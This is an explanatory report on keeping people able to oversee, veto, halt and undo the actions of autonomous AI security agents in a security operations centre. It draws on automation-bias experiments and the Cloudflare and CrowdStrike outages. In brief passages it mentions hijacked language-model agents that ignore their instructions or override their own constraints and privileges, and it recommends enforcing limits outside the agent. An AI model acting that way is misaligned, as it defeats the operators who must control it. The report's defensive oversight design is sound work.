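Greater automation helps operators more while it works but leaves them performing worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect. They found no middle level of automation that brought the gains without the loss. The trade-off was steepest when automation moved from analysing a situation to choosing the action. Across six studies of that step, its correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90.

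That figure is weaker than it seems. Only two of the six studies measured performance after a failure, and both were by the researchers who did the meta-analysis. The awareness result does not isolate one of the four effects, because the researchers also counted missed events and wrongly followed advice as signs of lost awareness. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. The general pattern is fairly well supported, but the numbers are not precise enough for a company to use them to choose settings.

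### When the aid stays silent

When an autonomous security system fails, it usually keeps running but misses something or recommends the wrong thing. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a test of that situation in a simulated flight, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials, 100 events required them to press a button. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly. For the six unannounced events, any response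 counted as correct.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with correct advice from the aid | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid stayed silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with wrong advice from the aid | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid caught 97 per cent of the events in the second row, and students with it only 59 per cent. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen. The students with the aid still did better overall, because it helped them with 11 routine events for every six or so where it hindered them. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) nevertheless treated the results as a warning about modern cockpits.

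Whether the aid helped overall depends on how much each event mattered. If the 12 events that the aid got wrong mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as the others, the students would have been better off without it. In a SOC, one missed intruder can easily matter more than hundreds of routine alerts.

The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They relied on it anyway, and those who felt it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. A company that surveys its analysts and finds them sceptical of AI has therefore learned little about how they will act on a night shift. The aid also did not make the task feel easier.

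These results give a rough estimate of one input to the approval formula, the share of wrong containments that a reviewer stops. The worked example assumed 60 per cent, but the students in Skitka's study resisted about 35 per cent of the wrong advice. Using 35 per cent raises the break-even cost of a wrong containment from about €800,000 to about €1.4 million, so asking for approval is worthwhile for fewer actions.

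### From students to security analysts

All but four of the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled used students, who typically worked alone on tasks they had just learned, with no career at stake and no memory of past outages. Experienced analysts should notice more, but they may also have watched the same system be right for two years, which no laboratory session can reproduce. Three of the pooled studies used experts, and their results did not stand out from the rest.

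In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning defended their doubts that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should study them directly and base design principles on the findings. That is a good reason not to apply the percentages to a SOC, but a weaker reason to ignore the pattern, which has appeared in several kinds of simulated work.

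Some evidence on professionals comes from medicine. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI advice raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. By that estimate, automation bias caused fewer than two mistakes per hundred scans, while the advice led to about nine more correct readings. The balance may differ in cyber security, where attackers adapt to the software.

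Evidence from SOCs themselves is more limited. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed practitioners about how they check alarms, and the "99%" in their title reflects the practitioners' own accounts. The figure is better evidence of what analysts expect from an alert than of how often detectors are wrong, although Mohsin and colleagues repeat it as a finding that up to 99 per cent of alerts can be false. People who expect a false alarm check less carefully. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, but one analyst can show both, by dismissing a noisy detector's alarm and then accepting an AI agent's tidy verdict on the same event.

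Mohsin and colleagues also cite a global study in which SOC teams ignored 67 per cent of their daily alerts, so an analyst who reads every alert would be an unrealistic baseline for judging a supervised machine.

*LLMs in the SOC* (2025), by Singh, Tariq and colleagues, examines what analysts use AI for when they are free to choose. It covers 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked what a command or other technical data meant, or for help with wording, and most exchanges lasted only one to three turns. They generally made decisions about attacks themselves.

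That is reassuring about the crudest form of automation bias. But an analyst who asks what a command does is getting help with the second level of situation awareness, and a wrong explanation can lead to a wrong decision that the analyst believes was independent. Asking also saves experienced analysts time, but beginners who always ask may never learn to read commands themselves. Records of questions cannot establish whether either problem occurs, because they do not show whether anyone checked the answers.

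None of these SOC studies gave people correct and incorrect advice on known cases and counted the errors, as Skitka and colleagues did with pilots' tasks. Mohsin and colleagues' port exercise came closest, but its results do not separate the cases where the AI was wrong. A useful experiment would give working analysts a mix of real attacks and harmless activity, with advice that is usually right, and compare them with colleagues who get no advice. It would have to last for weeks, since complacency takes time to develop. It would measure how often analysts block wrong containment actions and how often they block right ones, the two figures used in the approval formula. Field evidence on loss of skill would take longer, because researchers would have to test the same analysts before and after a few years of automation.

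### Would a better machine solve the problem?

Supporters of autonomy can argue that these effects on operators matter only while machines make many mistakes, and on average they are right. If a system misses six attacks in a hundred and its operator catches 59 per cent of those, the rate in Skitka's experiment, about 2.5 attacks in a hundred get past both. A system that misses only one in a hundred would let fewer through even if its operator caught none of them.

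But the operator contributes less as the machine improves. Suppose the energy company's ten analysts each review one request for approval a day. If one request in ten is wrong, each analyst sees a wrong one about every ten days. If one in a thousand is wrong, that becomes nearly three years. By then the analyst has approved almost a thousand correct requests in a row and has good reason to approve the next one too.

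Rare attacks are also harder to notice. In 2018 Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock gave volunteers a simulated office job with 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were attacks. Each attack was significantly more likely to succeed when the rate was 1 per cent. The researchers called this a prevalence paradox, because the more attacks the automation removes, the worse people become at spotting those that remain. The volunteers were doing clerical work, not security analysis, but analysts face attacks that are far rarer than one in a hundred.

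Attackers who know which product a company uses can test their tools against it until it no longer detects them, so the attacks that a better system misses are not a random sample. A system with excellent average performance can therefore fail repeatedly against one patient attacker, under the supervision of an operator who has not seen it fail before.

So the reply works for account resets, where the company can tolerate the machine's errors and needs no human back-up, but not for the plant link, where a single error could interrupt the energy supply. A company that keeps a person in the loop for that decision has to keep them capable of making it, which gets more expensive as the machine improves.

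### Remedies that rely on good intentions

Managers often add a second reviewer. Skitka's report includes a further experiment in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. The second student in each pair helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. Pairs missed as many events and followed as much wrong advice as students working alone. Neither a prompt to "verify" beside each recommendation nor training that told students they must verify helped.

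Students taught specifically about automation bias followed 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 among those with ordinary training. In the approval formula, that corresponds to stopping 57 per cent of wrong containments, which would bring the break-even back to about €850,000. But the training made no difference for events the aid did not flag. That may be because a person who distrusts a recommendation has something specific to check, while catching unflagged events would mean checking everything.

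BrainFacts reports that in hiring, reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not reduce their reliance on AI, but showing them several separate ratings instead of one overall score did.

A second person may still be useful, even though pairs failed. Both students watched the same screen, whereas the energy company's control room has its own information.

### Drills, manual work and planted cases

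Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and using simulators where that was impractical. Later experiments support this. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy returned an automated monitoring task to people for one ten-minute block, and those people were better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards.

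Because a SOC cannot switch off its defences for practice, it can let the system act as usual while an analyst investigates a copy of the same alert without seeing the system's verdict. Comparing the two answers afterwards gives the analyst practice with feedback, which Bainbridge considered essential, and may also expose the system's mistakes. This exercise has to stay a small part of the job. Bainbridge cites a study in which people with a computer aid did worse than people without one, because they still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

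Drills can give analysts practice that routine work does not. A static picture of the control panel is enough to train people for some industrial faults, but Bainbridge notes that faults recognised by changes over time need a simulator that also changes. Intrusions are in the second group, so analysts should work through a replayed attack minute by minute, sometimes with the autonomous system unavailable or wrong. Nobody can simulate an unknown attack, so the aim is to practise general strategies for finding out what is happening. Bainbridge saw an irony in training operators to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence.

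Reviewing real alerts will rarely test whether analysts notice a silent failure. Suppose the system closes 99,000 alerts a day, one of which belongs to a real attack, and analysts check 20 at random. They would come across a missed attack once every 13 or 14 years. To give analysts practice and measure how well they do, the company has to plant such cases.

A planted case might be a harmless imitation of an intruder that the system has been set to ignore, or a recommendation to isolate a server that is only running a back-up. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling analysts after each case that it was planted reduces this problem, since they can then judge the system on its real record. But it may also lead them to mistake a real attack for a test. Analysts should treat every case as real until a named person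 outside the shift says otherwise, and that person must be able to stop an approved response before it reaches a live machine.

If the company plants one case a week for each of ten analysts, it will have 50 results in five weeks. If the analysts stop 30 of the 50 wrong containments, the company can estimate that they catch 60 per cent, give or take about 14 percentage points. Even this rough estimate is far better than assuming that approval works. If they stop only ten, the break-even in the worked example rises to about €2.4 million, and the company should no longer rely much on approval to protect its file servers.

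## What the interface must show

If analysts approve 40 of 50 planted mistakes, they may have stopped paying attention. Their screen may also have left out the facts that would have exposed the mistakes, which more training would not fix.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out three requirements for people and robots that work as a team. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task and surroundings. Predictability means that each can foresee the other's actions well enough to rely on them when planning. Directability means that each can influence the other through orders, suggestions or warnings. The operator of a security system therefore needs to know what the system is doing and why, what it will do next, and how to change what it does.

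### Observability and predictability

An operator needs to see how far each action has progressed, as well as a list of alerts. An order to isolate a server may not take effect for several minutes, so a display that switches to "isolated" as soon as the system sends the order is wrong until then. The interface should distinguish between actions that the system has planned, ordered and confirmed as complete.

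Johnson and colleagues write that predictability comes from prior agreements and from models of how the other party behaves. The company's policy on which servers the system may isolate is one such agreement. The operator's model of the system comes from training and experience, and it goes out of date if the system keeps learning. A display can compensate by showing the system's next step and what would trigger it. To test predictability, the company can pause an exercise, ask operators what the system will do next, and compare their answers with what it does.

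Both requirements apply to people as well as to the system. The energy company's system mistakes an engineer for an intruder partly because it cannot observe the plant's repair schedule. Johnson and colleagues also include optional help, such as a colleague mentioning that it has started to rain. The security system can watch suspicious traffic without the control room's help, but staff there might postpone a repair if it alerted them early.

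Johnson and colleagues aim for enough observability and predictability to support the work that people and machines share. They warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, so designers should not show everything.

### One screen at eight minutes past four

Suppose the system has already reset a stolen account and isolated a laptop. At 04:08 it asks the on-duty operator to approve cutting the link to the plant while an engineer is remotely repairing a pump there. The operator's screen could look like this.

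| Line | What the operator reads |
|---|---|
| Action | Cut the link between the office and plant networks. Waiting for approval. |
| Time left | Answer by 04:20. Without an answer, the link stays open, as the control room chose for tonight. |
| Evidence | A supplier's account, signed in from a hotel, is changing pump settings. The isolated laptop contacted the same remote-access server at 03:50. |
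| Gaps | No access to repair records. Nobody has asked the control room. The pump's network sensor last reported at 03:41. |
| Confidence | In exercises, 10 of 14 similar alerts were attacks. No real cases. |
| Services affected | Remote repairs stop. The control room loses some live data. Effect on the energy supply unknown. |
| Alternatives rejected | Block only the supplier's account: an attacker may have others. Keep watching: an attacker could reach the machinery. |
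| Next step | After approval, the link closes within a second. The security system will not reopen it without an order. |
| Source and authority | The security system made this request under plant rule 4, which the head of security approved. The network supplier's software can also reopen the link. |

The *action* and *time left* lines come first because an operator who has just woken up needs to know whether the link is still open and what happens if nobody answers. The *evidence* line lists observations and leaves out the word "attack" because the operator has to judge whether they amount to one.

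The *gaps* line is probably the most useful one here. In the earlier handover, the operator didn't learn about the repair until 04:27. If the gaps had appeared on a phone screen at 04:08, the operator could have called the control room before getting out of bed.

The *confidence* line shows a record instead of a percentage. Ten attacks in 14 alerts is 71 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 88 per cent. The organisers of an exercise also decide how many of its alerts are real, so the rate may be different in normal operation. If a successful attack and a mistaken cut would each cost €5 million, the operator should cut the link whenever an attack is more likely than not. The operator cannot determine that from this record, but might be able to by calling the control room.

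Researchers know little about how best to present confidence to analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies test how different designs affect decisions to escalate an alert. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) recommends showing ranges and blind spots. She also warns that "high risk" and "low risk" labels lead people to accept or reject advice too early. This is sensible, but she deliberately left such labels out of her prototype, so she did not test the warning.

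The *services affected* field lets the operator judge a technical action by its effect on the business, and shows when the inventory lacks that information. The *alternatives rejected* give the operator specific grounds to disagree with the system's choice. For example, an operator who knows that the supplier has only one account can see that blocking it would be enough. The *next step* lets the operator predict what the system will do, and the *source and authority* line identifies whose rule applies and which other company the operator may have to call.

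Nine lines are a lot to read at four in the morning, so a phone could show the first four, with the rest one tap away. The control room needs only one line: "The security system has asked to cut the remote link. Is anyone using it?"

### Explanations that persuade

An AI agent could also write a fluent paragraph arguing that the hotel sign-in is an attack. Whether the operator should see it depends on what purpose it serves. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them achieve a goal, such as deciding whether to rely on the advice.

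Suppose the system asked to cut the link mainly because of the unusual hour, but the paragraph gives the changes to the pump as the reason. The changes are real and the explanation may be persuasive, but an operator who investigates the pump settings will be checking something that played no part in the decision. The company can test for this by deleting the pump changes from a copy of the record and running the analysis again. If the system still makes the same request, the pump changes were probably not the reason. Sun describes a family of such methods and notes that scoring pieces of the input one at a time misses combinations. The hour may matter only together with the hotel, for example, so the company also has to delete pairs of facts.

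An explanation can accurately describe how the system reached a wrong decision. For example, it may correctly report that the system relied on the time of an activity, even though the timing may be innocent. In practice, explanations should be judged by whether they help people reject wrong advice, and three recent experiments measured this.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice that was right three times in four. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims and asked whether they would use each verdict or do more research. Some participants also received an explanation of the verdict, and others received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

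In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested 167 professional security analysts on emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdicts that Microsoft's AI agent gave, with its reasons. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono reversed some verdicts and attached plausible reasons, often taken from similar emails.

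| Experiment | Condition | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | No explanation | 40.0% |
| | Written explanation | 37.7% |
| Warren and colleagues | No explanation | 64.5% |
| | Verdict explained | 60.5% |
| | Uncertainty explained | 67.9% |
| Bono, harmless email called malicious | No AI (share judged correctly) | 52% |
| | AI verdict and reasons | 46% |
| Bono, malicious email called harmless | No AI (share judged correctly) | 83% |
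| | AI verdict and reasons | 54% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. Analysts who read a plausible reason for ignoring a malicious email missed it 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for analysts working alone. The trial does not separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdict, because analysts saw both together. Bono had also told the analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct 95 per cent of the time, so trusting those verdicts was reasonable. Each analyst judged only one email of each reversed kind.

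Bono concludes that people add little by reviewing emails the agent classifies as harmless, and supports letting the agent close them. That may be right on average, but nobody would then catch the malicious emails the agent misses. The trial also provides figures from professional analysts for the approval formula. Working with the agent, analysts rejected 46 per cent of its false alarms and wrongly dismissed 12 per cent of the real attacks it flagged. If they treated requests for containment the same way, the break-even cost would rise from about €800,000 to about €1.7 million, so approval would be worthwhile for fewer actions.

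Explanations improved decisions in Mishra and colleagues' experiment by making people agree with the machine more often. Participants followed 74.6 per cent of correct advice with an explanation and 69.9 per cent without. More agreement helps when the machine is usually right and the person usually does worse, but an operator deciding about the plant link is there for the cases where the machine is wrong.

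Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that wrong AI labels misled tutors 66 per cent of the time and lay people 75.5 per cent, but the difference between the groups was no longer significant when they read the AI's reasoning instead. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text misled people without AI experience most often (73.3 per cent) and people with experience much less (36.9 per cent). Bar charts misled the experienced group most, at 59 per cent, so replacing text with graphics would not help all users.

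Rajhans compared four displays in a simulated security operations centre, with 12 analysts and 12 students. Participants classified 65 per cent of alerts correctly with confidence bars, 71 per cent with short written reasons, 78 per cent with counterfactuals, and 82 per cent with a confidence bar that opened to show reasons. A counterfactual is a statement of what would change the verdict, such as "if a repair were under way, this alert would have low priority". Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, did not report separately how people handled wrong advice, so the better displays may have worked partly by making people agree with the system more often.

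Counterfactual explanations are still promising for the plant link because they give the operator a fact to check. Participants took longer with them than with written reasons (21.2 seconds per alert, compared with 16.7) and found them more tiring. The extra seconds hardly matter when an operator is deciding whether to disconnect a power plant, but they would add up over thousands of routine alerts.

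Written explanations can also lead people to check less of the evidence. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study relied on the source documents more than on anything else, yet only 55 to 57 per cent of those given a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83 per cent of those without one. The energy company should therefore show the evidence, and any gaps in it, on the first screen and put any written explanation behind a button.

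Software can help by collecting that evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that gathers records from several systems and drafts a report, leaving the decision to the analyst. Two researchers working in a SOC first used it for their own triage, and experienced analysts then used it voluntarily for four months. But such a tool also determines what the analyst never sees, so it should list the searches that failed or returned nothing.

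### Why separate alerts do not add up

An engineer's sign-in at four in the morning may set off three detectors for the same harmless reason. A display that counts the alerts would show three, perhaps with a red "critical" label.

If three detectors as accurate as those in the earlier base-rate example all raised an alert, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance of an attack would be 99.99 per cent. If the same harmless events always set off all three, the chance would be about 1 per cent, the same as after a single alert. The operator sees three alerts in both cases, so the display also has to show what the alerts have in common, such as a sensor, a record or an AI model.

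People readily mistake agreement between AI assessments for confirmation. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants one AI model's separate assessments of each car's photographs and specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the model's overall advice was no more accurate when the two assessments agreed. Participants rejected 25 per cent of the wrong advice when they could see the agreement, compared with 37.5 per cent when they could not.

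A better display groups alerts by incident. It collects alerts about the same accounts and machines from around the same time and shows each kind of evidence on one line. The 2021 attack on the Illinois supercomputing centre produced more than a thousand alerts, nearly all about scanning and log-in attempts. Grouping would reduce those to two lines and make the malicious download easy to find.

Grouping alerts can also link unrelated events. The stolen password and the pump repair involve the same remote-access server on the same night, so the system may present the repair as the attacker's next move. The screen should show why the system grouped the alerts and let the operator separate them.

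### Conflicts and silence

If the network supplier's software keeps reopening the plant link, a display that lists only the security system's actions will show a growing number of successful containments. The display should show both systems' actions together: "The security system has closed the link four times since 04:10, and the network supplier's software has reopened it each time. Call the supplier."

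The instruction matters because people may see a conflict without acting on it. In their experiment, Mishra and colleagues did not tell participants what a disagreement between the two assessments meant or what to do about it. Participants rejected 46.7 per cent of wrong advice when they could see that the assessments disagreed, and 46.2 per cent when they could not.

A subsystem that has stopped reporting is harder to notice, because an empty list of alerts may mean either that the network is quiet or that the detector has stopped. In August 2003, before a blackout that cut power to 50 million people, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio energy company, stopped working properly at 14:14. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, an investigation by the North American grid reliability organisation NERC, found that support staff remained unaware until a server failed 40 minutes later. FirstEnergy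 had no way to detect a failure of its alarms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, control room operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees, and they took no action that might have contained the blackout.

The usual way to detect a failed sensor or agent is a heartbeat, a short message that it sends at regular intervals. If the heartbeat stops, the display should mark that part of the network as unwatched instead of leaving it green. A heartbeat proves only that a program is running, so the company should also send harmless test events past each sensor and check that the alerts arrive.

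### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a fault in Bot Management, a security component of Cloudflare's network, made much of the web unavailable for about three hours. The network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. Bot Management scores each request by how likely it is to come from an automated program. It relies on a file of traits that Cloudflare updates every few minutes and sends to its whole network to keep up with attackers.

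Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicate entries. The file normally contained about 60 traits, but the faulty version exceeded the 200-trait limit of the software that read it, and the software crashed. By the company's timeline, customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28.

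Staff started investigating within four minutes, but they did not focus on replacing the file until 13:37. Several signals pointed them elsewhere.

| Signal | How it misled staff | What a better display would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| The network failed, recovered and failed again | Internal faults rarely behave like this, so staff suspected an attack | The changes followed the five-minute schedule for new files |
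| Workers KV, a storage service, returned errors | It looked like the source, so staff tried to repair it first | Workers KV depends on the software that was crashing |
| Cloudflare's status page went down | Another company's systems host it, so an attacker seemed to be hitting both | The page shares no systems with Cloudflare's network, and nothing linked the two failures |
| Large attacks had taken place recently | Staff feared another one | Network routes were clear, and the errors came from Cloudflare's own servers |

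The file caused the first signal because engineers were updating the database in stages. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it, and the whole network could recover when a good one arrived. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* notes that the team lost time gathering details of a nonexistent attack.

Outside observers had a clearer view of the last signal. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that the routes to Cloudflare had no unusual delays or data loss, but its servers returned an error code for internal failures. This is evidence against a flood of traffic clogging the network, although an attack that overloads servers can produce the same errors.

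In hindsight, a useful screen would have shown which version of the file each server had loaded, how many traits that version contained and whether the server was working. Staff could then have seen that servers failed after loading a file with more than 200 traits. A list of recent changes would have been less useful because Cloudflare changes its software several times a day, so the change to database permissions might not have stood out.

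A display that tracked only errors would have missed part of the damage at Cloudflare. Customers on an older version of its software saw no errors, but the software gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked bots would have turned away real people while the servers appeared healthy. The display also has to track bot scores and flag a sudden change in their pattern.

Cloudflare's debugging tools also slowed down the network because they used so much computing power to record the errors. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) adds that the company's own security controls kept staff from tools they needed, and that some internal systems failed along with the services they supported. Many customers could not sign in to their control panel because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down.

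By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup access to 18 key services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 staff. The energy company needs similar backup access, because its operators reach their screen through a sign-in service that can lock them out during an attack. A basic copy of the display could run on separate equipment with its own accounts. This copy would need strong protection, because its list of sensors that have stopped reporting would show an intruder which parts of the network are unmonitored.

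## Limiting, stopping and undoing the system's actions

An operator who can see that the system is about to disconnect a pump engineer still needs a way to prevent it. Johnson and colleagues call this ability directability. In a security system, it depends on some mechanisms that limit the damage before anyone notices a mistake and others that let a person cancel, reverse or stop the system's actions.

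### Limits set in advance

A company can list the machines and accounts that the system must never act on, and cap how many others it may affect in a given period. If a faulty detection rule flags all 5,000 of the energy company's laptops and the system isolates one every second, every employee is offline after about 83 minutes. With a cap of 20 isolations an hour, the same mistake affects about 28 laptops in that time.

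The cap also restricts correct responses. If ransomware reaches 300 laptops in an hour, a system that may isolate only 20 leaves 280 connected. When the system reaches the cap, it should therefore alert an operator who can raise the limit. An attacker who knows about the cap could use it up by provoking false alarms, so the company should reserve part of it for alerts that are rarely false. The company also needs smaller caps for important groups of machines. Isolating 20 marketing laptops is a nuisance, but the same cap would let the system isolate all four control room workstations, which would be an emergency.

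Lists of protected machines go out of date. The joint guidance on AI agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies warns that agents may gain access they should not have if such lists are incomplete. It also warns against checking permissions only when a system starts, because the system may act on a permission that no longer applies. The energy company could treat any machine missing from its inventory as protected until somebody classifies it. That would leave some infected machines connected for longer, but prevent the system from isolating a new, unregistered control room computer.

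A limit is more reliable if the company enforces it outside the agent, because a language-model agent can lose an instruction during a long task, and a hijacked one can ignore it. The guidance recommends that agents be unable to override their constraints or change their own privileges. With a cap of twenty isolations, for example, separate software would count the orders and refuse the twenty-first, whatever reason the agent gave.

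### Vetoes and expiry times

A veto period gives the operator time to cancel an action before it happens. The energy company allows two minutes before the system isolates a file server, which is enough for one decision. But if a faulty rule triggers 200 isolations at once, an operator who needs ten seconds for each can judge only 12 before the other 188 go ahead. The operator therefore needs a single command that pauses every action triggered by a particular rule.

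Circumstances can also change during the two minutes that the system waits for a veto. Amazon's 2025 outage began when a program acted on an outdated check. A security system could make the same mistake, so it should check its evidence again immediately before acting. A veto should also last for a set time, because otherwise the system may propose isolating the same server a minute later. For example, an operator could tell the system not to isolate the server before six unless it has new evidence.

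Automatic expiry limits how long an unnoticed mistake lasts. A containment with an expiry time ends by itself unless a person or system renews it. The Australian guidance recommends expiry timers for authority that agents delegate to one another, and the same idea works for containment. Suppose a hospital's agent sends fifty organisations a false warning about a cloud provider's addresses, and they block those addresses. If each block expires after four hours without fresh evidence, the turbine firm that uses the provider gets its connection back without having to contact all fifty organisations.

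Attackers can wait for a temporary containment to expire. The median intruder in Mandiant's investigations went undetected for 14 days, so a four-hour containment would barely delay a patient one. Automatic expiry suits blocks on outside addresses better than it suits the isolation of a laptop that still has malicious software on it. When an infected laptop's containment expires, the system should ask an operator what to do instead of reconnecting it. The company also has to prevent the system from renewing a containment based only on its own earlier assessment, because repeated renewals could extend it indefinitely. The timer should run on the device that enforces the block, because a timer in the central system may stop when that system fails.

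### Undoing an action

Rollback returns a machine, account or setting to an earlier state. It requires a record of that state and a working connection to the machine. It cannot reverse every consequence of an action. If the system cuts a plant's network link while a pump is receiving new settings, the company can reopen the link within a minute, but the pump will still have only half of those settings.

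Restoring a whole configuration can also undo too much. Suppose the system wrongly blocks an address at 04:05, and a colleague correctly blocks another at 04:15. If the operator restores the firewall's settings from 04:00, both blocks disappear. A safer tool reverses individual actions and shows who ordered each one and which later actions depend on it. The order of reversal also matters, because the attack can resume if the operator reconnects the file server while the infected laptop is online.

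The Australian guidance recommends being able to return an agent to an earlier, known-good version. Doing so prevents the faulty version from making more mistakes, but it does not reconnect the laptops that version has already isolated, so somebody has to do that separately.

### Stopping is also an action

At 04:30, the operator discovers that the security system has isolated 12 laptops and the file server. One laptop belongs to the employee whose password the attacker stole, but the other isolations are mistakes. The operator wants to stop the system, but "stop" could mean any of three commands.

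| Command | What it changes | What it leaves in place | Danger during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt new actions | The system isolates, resets and blocks nothing more | Sensors, alerts and existing containments | The attacker moves to another machine, and nothing contains it |
| Reverse past actions | Isolated machines and locked accounts work again | The system's freedom to act, so it may repeat its mistakes | The attacker regains the first laptop |
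| Switch the defence off | Detection and response both end | Perhaps the existing containments, depending on the product | Nobody can see what the attacker does next |

In this case, the operator should stop the system from isolating more machines, then reconnect the 11 harmless laptops and the file server one by one. Switching the whole system off would remove the sensors needed to tell the harmless laptops from the infected one. A full shutdown makes sense only when the security software is itself doing the damage, because it is crashing machines or an intruder controls it.

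A halt can cost money too. In the earlier cost example, a real attack caused €2,000 of damage a minute, so a half-hour halt could cost €60,000 if nobody contained the attacker by hand. An operator who is busy with the file server may also forget that the system is halted. The company can set an end time for the halt, or halt only isolations and let the system keep resetting accounts.

Some products can now interrupt an agent partway through a task. CrowdStrike, for example, advertises a control that lets analysts pause or stop agents working in a SOC. This is useful, but it matters where the agent stops. If it has closed a plant's old remote-access route and not yet opened the replacement, stopping it leaves the plant's engineer without either route. Designers need to divide such tasks into steps so that it is safe to stop between them, and the display should show which steps are complete.

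Even a simple halt has to reach several subsystems, some of which other companies run.

| Subsystem | What it has to do | If it does not receive the command |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Issue no new orders | Orders continue, and every other subsystem has to refuse them |
| Queue of orders | Hold orders that have not taken effect | An isolation ordered at 04:29 takes effect at 04:36 |
| Software on laptops and servers | Refuse new isolation orders | A laptop that was offline obeys an old order when it reconnects |
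| Firewall | Keep its current rules and accept no new ones | It blocks the engineer's address although the plant link is open |
| Cloud sign-in service | Stop locking accounts automatically | It locks the operator out |
| Network supplier's software | Leave connections as they are | It reopens a link that the operator wants to keep closed |

The screen should show which subsystems have confirmed the stop command and which have not, because a single "stopped" light would be misleading if the firewall had missed the command. The company should also test the command in exercises on live equipment. For the last two rows, it also needs to get the other companies' agreement before an attack occurs.

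Alternatively, the company can make permission to act expire, so that each subsystem may act only if it has received a new permission within, for instance, the last minute. To halt the system, the operator stops sending permissions. A subsystem that loses contact also stops within a minute. The serious drawback is that an attacker can stop the defence by cutting the connection. The company might accept that risk for the system's ability to cut the plant link, but not for its ability to isolate laptops.

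### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. The crashes grounded flights and took television broadcasts off air, according to ABC News' *CrowdStrike executive apologizes to Congress for July global tech outage*. No attacker was involved, and operators at the affected companies had no chance to veto the update.

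CrowdStrike's Falcon has a sensor on each protected computer. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, and loads early during startup to catch malicious software that also loads early. An error in this part can crash the whole computer.

The sensor received two kinds of update. New versions of the software went through extensive tests and a gradual release, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. That setting did not delay content files, which describe the behaviour the sensor should look for and went out much faster. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports that CrowdStrike sent 10 to 12 of these files a day. An automated validator checked them, but CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists their gradual release only as a planned improvement.

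At that rate, CrowdStrike was sending about 4,000 content updates a year. Even if only one in 4,000 were dangerous, customers could expect about one a year.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company added a feature to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Tests did not expose the mismatch because they accepted any value for the missing input, so the sensor never had to read it. The first content released for the feature also accepted any value for that input.

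At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file that required a particular value for the twenty-first input. The validator was written for 21 inputs, and it approved the file. When sensors tried to read the missing twenty-first value, they read past the end of the list in memory, and Windows crashed.

According to the company's preliminary review, it released the file partly because it trusted the validator and because earlier releases had worked. None of the four releases since March had used the input that caused the crash, so they were poor evidence that the new file would work. A company can make the same mistake when it gives an autonomous system more freedom after a run of successes.

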